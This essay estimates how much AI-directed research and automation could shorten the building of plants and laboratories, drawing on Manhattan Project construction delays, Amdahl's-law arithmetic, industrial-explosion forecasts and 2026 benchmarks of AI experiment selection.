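Most large data centres still take a year or more to build, even for companies with plenty of money and every reason to hurry. AI systems might eventually do the research, draw the plans, order the parts, schedule the crews and tell each worker what to do next. The wartime records show what delayed each plant, which helps to estimate whether laboratories, pilot plants and factories could then multiply in months.

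### Thinking, making and waiting

The wartime delays were of three kinds, and most problems involved all three. Some delays ended when somebody worked out a design, a schedule or the cause of a fault. Others lasted until people had made, moved or installed enough equipment. The rest came from physical processes that nobody could hurry, such as radioactive decay.

| Problem | Thinking | Making and moving | Waiting |
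|---|---|---|---|
| K-25's barrier | Choosing and improving a material | Re-equipping the Decatur factory | Letting the cascade settle |
| Y-12's magnets | Tracing short circuits to damp and dirt | Rewinding coils, cleaning pipes | Drying the oil |
| Hanford's slugs | Finding a way to seal the cans | Canning about 70,000 slugs | 40-hour steam tests |
| Xenon in the B Reactor | Identifying the gas | Loading more tubes | Letting the xenon decay |

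Because of the magnet failure, Y-12's first racetrack was not ready for regular use until about 123 days after its trial began. Even if engineers had known the cause on the first day, the cleaning and rewinding would have taken about 79 of those days. They had found rust in another cooling circuit in August, and could have saved more time by cleaning the oil pipes before the trial. AI might therefore help most by preventing such failures, which would save time on repairs as well as diagnosis.

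No amount of intelligence would have shortened the physical waits without a change of process. Smyth warned in the official account, *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)*, reproduced by Atomic Archive, that a separation plant might need weeks or months to reach steady operation, and that planners had to add this to the construction time.

Much of the research also depended on making things. According to Nuclear Weapon Archive's *The Separation Of The Uranium Isotopes By Gaseous Diffusion*, another chapter of Smyth's account, scientists understood the theory of gaseous diffusion well by 1942 but still lacked adequate pumps and barriers. Smyth wrote that, as with Hanford's slugs, people developed the barrier largely by trial and error and found a really satisfactory answer only at the last minute. Early in 1944 about 5 per cent of the new barrier samples were good enough,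 and by April about 45 per cent were. An AI system might have suggested better recipes, but somebody would still have had to make and test each batch.

### How much time instant thinking could save

Suppose that a project takes a time T and that thinking makes up a share s of its critical path. If the thinking became instant and nothing else changed, the project would take (1 − s)T. The greatest possible speed-up is therefore:

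T / ((1 − s)T) = 1/(1 − s)

Speeding up one part of a project can save no more than the time that part takes, a limit computer scientists call Amdahl's law. If thinking takes up half the critical path, AI that speeds up only the thinking can make the project at most twice as fast. A tenfold speed-up is possible only if thinking takes up at least 90 per cent of the critical path.

Roosevelt approved K-25 on 28 December 1942. According to the Manhattan District, the plant produced its first enriched uranium 27 months later, in March 1945. (The Department of Energy says February, which would shorten the last step by a month.) Two chains of work had to finish before the plant could start.

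The barrier chain began with about 12½ months of research and argument, until the Army chose the powder barrier in January 1944. Re-equipping the factory and learning to make the barrier then took until about October, when the operators accepted the first process building. The building chain began with about eight months of deciding how large the plant should be and how far it should enrich uranium. Crews then took ten months to get the first building ready for the barrier, finishing in June 1944. Fitting, leak tests, chemical treatment and settling took about five months after October.

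The barrier chain was the longer one. Its research took 12½ of the 27 months, or 46 per cent, so the formula gives a maximum speed-up of 1.86 and a finish after 14½ months. But the buildings were not ready that early, so instant barrier research would have saved only four months.

| Change | Buildings ready, month | Barrier ready, month | First product, month | Months saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
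| None | 18 | 22 | 27 | – |
| Instant barrier research | 18 | 9½ | 23 | 4 |
| Instant decisions on the plant | 10 | 22 | 27 | 0 |
| Both instant | 10 | 9½ | 15 | 12 |

Overlapping work limits how much time can be saved by speeding up one part of it. The Army did most of the barrier research during construction, so eliminating the research would still have left the time needed for construction. To gain a year, AI would have had to speed up both. The two were also connected. The Department of Energy writes that Kellex had a general layout by March 1943 but could not finalise the design without knowing the components, so work languished.

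Even the saving of 12 months is optimistic, because it assumes Houdaille-Hershey already had a factory to equip. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Decatur, IL* dates the start of construction there to 1 April 1943, and builders were still at work when the Army changed the barrier nine and a half months later. If equipping the factory had to wait until those months had passed, barrier would have been ready in month 19 and the first product in month 24. Building and equipping could probably have overlapped in part, so with instant thinking K-25 might have started between 15 and 24 months after approval. A start within six months would have required thinking to have taken up 78 per cent of the critical path.

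### A plant with most of the thinking already done

K-27 shows how fast crews could build when they had almost nothing new to invent. According to the Manhattan District, they ran the first units on 28 September 1945, 178 days after breaking ground. The plant began processing uranium 79 days later, on 16 December. The District had insisted that it be working by 1 January, and credited what it called "extraordinary speed" to copying a section of K-25.

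Almost a third of those eight and a half months came after the first machines had run. AI could have helped plan deliveries and find leaks, but manufacturers would still have had to make the heavy electrical equipment.

AI could do more to increase the number of copies of a plant built at once. The Army had few people who understood a diffusion plant. A company can run the same AI model at every site and apply the lessons from one site to all the others. If ten sites each had the equipment and crews to build a K-27, all ten plants might be finished in the time it takes to build one. The difficulty would then be getting ten sets of transformers, pumps and barrier.

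### Forecasts of yearly doubling

More optimistic forecasts assume that AI will also transform physical labour. *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), a note by Forethought, a research group that studies the effects of advanced AI, begins with people working under AI direction. Workers could wear phones with cameras and microphones so that AI systems could watch them work and advise them. Forethought estimates that individual workers would become about twice as productive and firms about three times as productive, and that the number of manual workers might double as people left office jobs. Multiplying these gives a twelvefold rise in physical output, which Forethought rounds to tenfold.

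The gain for a single priority project would be much smaller. The threefold rise for firms comes from bringing average companies up to the level of the best, and the Manhattan Project had already hired some of the best in DuPont, Chrysler and Union Carbide. A priority project can also recruit extra workers without waiting for office jobs to disappear. That leaves perhaps a twofold gain from better work by each person, and only on tasks limited by labour.

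After this stage, Forethought expects robots to replace human labour and build more robots. It estimates how quickly they could multiply by comparing American manufacturers' physical capital with their output. In 2022, manufacturers used $5.4 trillion of capital to add $2.6 trillion of value. (The note gives these figures in billions, which must be a slip.) At that rate, factories would take about two years to produce their own value. This estimate leaves out the cost of human labour, but Forethought thinks that working day and night would roughly offset it, and that better management by AI could cut the doubling time to about a year.

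As a check, the note considers a robot that costs $100,000 and does $240,000 of work a year, which would pay for itself in five months. The cost of building new factories lengthens the payback time to one or two years, and cheaper design and management shorten it to about one year. These methods are rough by the note's own account, and its appendix ends with a longer estimate of "a few years" for the first doublings.

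*AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder 2026) reaches a similar figure from more detailed data. Binder, a researcher at the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving, used US government tables of what each of 402 industries bought from the others in 2017 and what machines and buildings each owned. Binder then calculated the fastest an economy could grow if it needed no human workers and reinvested all its output. Production would double about once a year, or in well under two years with construction delays. If the economy reinvested only half its output, doubling would take 20 months.

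The calculation assumes AI that can do any job a person could do remotely, and robots the AI can control well enough to replace manual workers. It assumes no new science and keeps the production methods of 2017, which Binder considers conservative.

These estimates are for an economy that is already automated. Binder expects total production to take several years to double from today's level, because there are few robots and the machine tools to make them are scarce. Electricity generation would double in about four years and again in another two. During the early boom, the prices of physical goods would rise as investors competed for machinery and construction workers.

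A doubling time is also different from a construction time. If 100 factories become 200 in a year, each new one may still have taken a year to build, and all of them may use a process that engineers already understood. The tables show how fast an economy could copy known plants, but not how long engineers would need to find a barrier for K-25.

### Parts, people, testing and permission

Parts would be the first obstacle for any large building programme. In the war, car-industry firms such as Chrysler eased some shortages by converting factories. Forethought expects the same with robots, since manufacturers could convert existing factories before having to build new ones. However, conversion took ten months at Decatur, and a factory that switches to robots stops making something else. Raw materials would probably not stop growth soon. Binder points out that mining is only about 1 per cent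 of output, so even much costlier minerals would slow growth little.

Skilled labour could run short even if AI did all the design. Binder replies that if people still had to do one task in 20, the workers freed from the other 19 could move to it, and production could grow twentyfold before labour ran out. The arithmetic is sound for an economy with years to adjust, but a builder who needs 300 machinists this summer cannot use accountants whose work AI has taken over unless they can learn machining quickly.

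Young women ran Y-12's calutrons better than the laboratory staff did, which gives some reason for optimism about training, but their job was to watch meters and turn knobs. Welding a vacuum-tight pipe takes longer to learn, and AI instruction might shorten the training without removing the need for practice.

Testing a new plant is hard to speed up because each fault may hide the next. Between 400 and 600 people spent eight months testing K-25's equipment. Gosling writes that the plant was undergoing formal leak tests early in 1945 and that Union Carbide had worked out most of its problems by March. AI could read thousands of instruments at once and suggest where to look for leaks, but crews would still have to reach each one, repair it and pump the air out again.

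Forethought concedes much of this in its note. A new factory now takes one or two years to build, and Forethought says that very ambitious ones can be ready in under a year. If the number of robots doubled every five months, builders would have to finish factories in weeks. Forethought expects "very large cost penalties" for such haste and thinks it would probably require significant new technology. It therefore prefers a longer doubling time, at which these penalties seem manageable.

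Governments and voters may also refuse permission. Binder replies that if one state bans the robots, the work will move to a neighbouring state, and that countries will fear falling behind rivals that allow them. This is a good reason to doubt that bans would stop the work permanently, but moving would still delay a plant due in nine months, because the builder would need another site and another grid connection. AI could prepare a permit application in hours, but it could not shorten a 60-day public consultation.

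### Whether better predictions could replace parallel plants

If AI could predict which process would work first, a builder might save the time and cost of building plants for the others.

Jaffe and Sherburn (2026), in *TasteVal*, tested how well AI models choose experiments. They wrote eight AI research problems, such as selecting training data for a language model. The model under test described an experiment, a separate AI agent wrote and ran the code, and the model used the results to decide what to try next. Each attempt was limited to 40 hours on one H100 chip and 120 hours overall. They also recruited 24 human experts to work with the same coding agent, and compared the models with the best expert attempt on each problem.

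Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as that standard, so it typically needed less than half the computing time to reach the same score. The uncertainty is large, with a 95 per cent range of 1.15 to 4.37. The leading models' efficiency on this measure has doubled about every three months since December 2025. The quality of their final results, regardless of the time used, has doubled only about every 15 months. Final quality may matter more for a programme like K-25, which could not have used a poor barrier even if it had been found quickly.

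Jaffe and Sherburn also asked models to use earlier runs to predict the scores of 1,173 experiments. A naive guess is that each score will equal the last one. The best models had closed about half the gap between the error of that guess and the estimated error that random variation makes unavoidable. If the trend continues, models will close 90 per cent of the gap by October 2030.

The tests were easier in several ways than building an unfamiliar plant. The researchers chose the problems, and a model could get a reliable score in minutes. When the researchers hid the scoring method on four of the problems, the efficiency of two models fell by roughly half, though with so few problems the drop could be chance. Kellex had no comparably quick way to evaluate a barrier, because the final test was to run it in the plant.

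None of the 540 classified solutions contained a component new to the literature, and most of the better ones combined or modified known methods. Combining known methods or modifying them might still have helped with the barrier, since Clarence Johnson's successful version also built on other people's work. More worryingly, the models were worse than the experts at judging whether a result was significant. The strongest experts first measured how much scores varied by chance, while one leading model rarely repeated an experiment. The mesh barrier failed partly because its quality varied from piece to piece, which an experimenter who tested each recipe once would have missed.

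A smaller study was less encouraging, finding little evidence that AI models can tell which experiments to try first. Kanke (2026), in *rTaste*, had six leading models propose and rank experiments based on seven papers about language processing. Of 415 proposals, AI auditors judged 194 sound, valuable and new. The models' top choices matched the auditors' favourites more often than random picks did, but Kanke could not show that they were better than taking the first experiment each model had written down.

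How good would predictions have to be to replace parallel plants? Suppose again that three methods have independent delays of anywhere from 0 to 12 months. The fastest is 3 months late on average, the middle one 6 and the slowest 9. An adviser picks the fastest with probability q and otherwise picks either of the others at random. The expected delay is:

3q + 7.5(1 − q) months

| Chance of picking the fastest | Expected delay, months | Extra delay compared with building all three |
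|---|---|---|
| One in three | 6.0 | 3.0 |
| 60% | 4.8 | 1.8 |
| 80% | 3.9 | 0.9 |
| 90% | 3.45 | 0.45 |

If finishing a month sooner would have ended the war a month sooner, the extra plants would have been worth the money even with an adviser who was right nine times in ten. Brookings puts the cost of a month of the war at $73 billion, so the expected delay of 0.45 months would have cost about $33 billion, compared with $21.6 billion for the whole project. A month is usually worth far less in peacetime, so good predictions could easily justify building only one plant.

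AI could also make it much cheaper to study many alternatives in parallel. Smyth, again in the Atomic Archive text, wrote that building Hanford during the research forced people to investigate many alternatives and unlikely causes of failure, and that a large percentage of their results would never be used. With AI doing more of this work, a future programme might study 50 processes, test ten and build two at full size. The studies would not be fully independent if they all relied on the same AI model, since a mistake in the model could appear in all of them.

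### Laboratories and pilot plants

Laboratories that need only computers are the easiest to multiply. In Jaffe and Sherburn's tests, an attempt by Opus 5.5 cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for one by a human expert, including salary. A company with enough chips could start a thousand attempts on the same day.

Physical laboratories have to wait for equipment and often for samples. X-10, the pilot plant for Hanford, sets a high standard for speed, because DuPont had its reactor running nine months after construction began. The plant and its laboratories cost $11.9 million to build. According to the Nuclear Museum, DuPont had the blueprints for the chemical separation plant ready in time for construction to begin in March 1943, a month after work started on the site, so drawing them faster would have saved about a month at most.

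The autonomous laboratories planned under the Genesis Mission may eventually allow a modern comparison. The best measure would be the time and money spent between approval and a result that changed somebody's plans, since opening dates alone would show little. X-10 was useful because within months it had supplied the samples that ruled out a gun-type plutonium bomb.

### New processes and known ones

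K-25's dates suggest that, for an unknown process, even instant thinking would have let builders finish the plant between 1.1 and 1.8 times as fast. The gain could be larger where computer models predict materials well, because engineers would make fewer bad batches and avoid rebuilding factories. It would be smaller where the only convincing test is a long run of the full-size plant. An AI-directed programme could plausibly match or beat the wartime pace if it could get parts and workers as quickly as the Army did, but it would probably still need a year or two to build a plant as large and unfamiliar as K-25.

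Copying a known plant takes less thinking than designing a new one, so AI would save less time on each project but might allow many more projects at once. The wartime copies took from 69 days (to start S-50's first racks) to just over a year (for each of Hanford's later reactors). Small laboratories built from standard equipment could multiply within months if suppliers had the equipment in stock. How many copies of a large factory could be built would depend on how fast the makers of transformers, pumps and machine tools could expand. Binder estimates that total production would take several years to double the first time, even with AI that could do any remote job.
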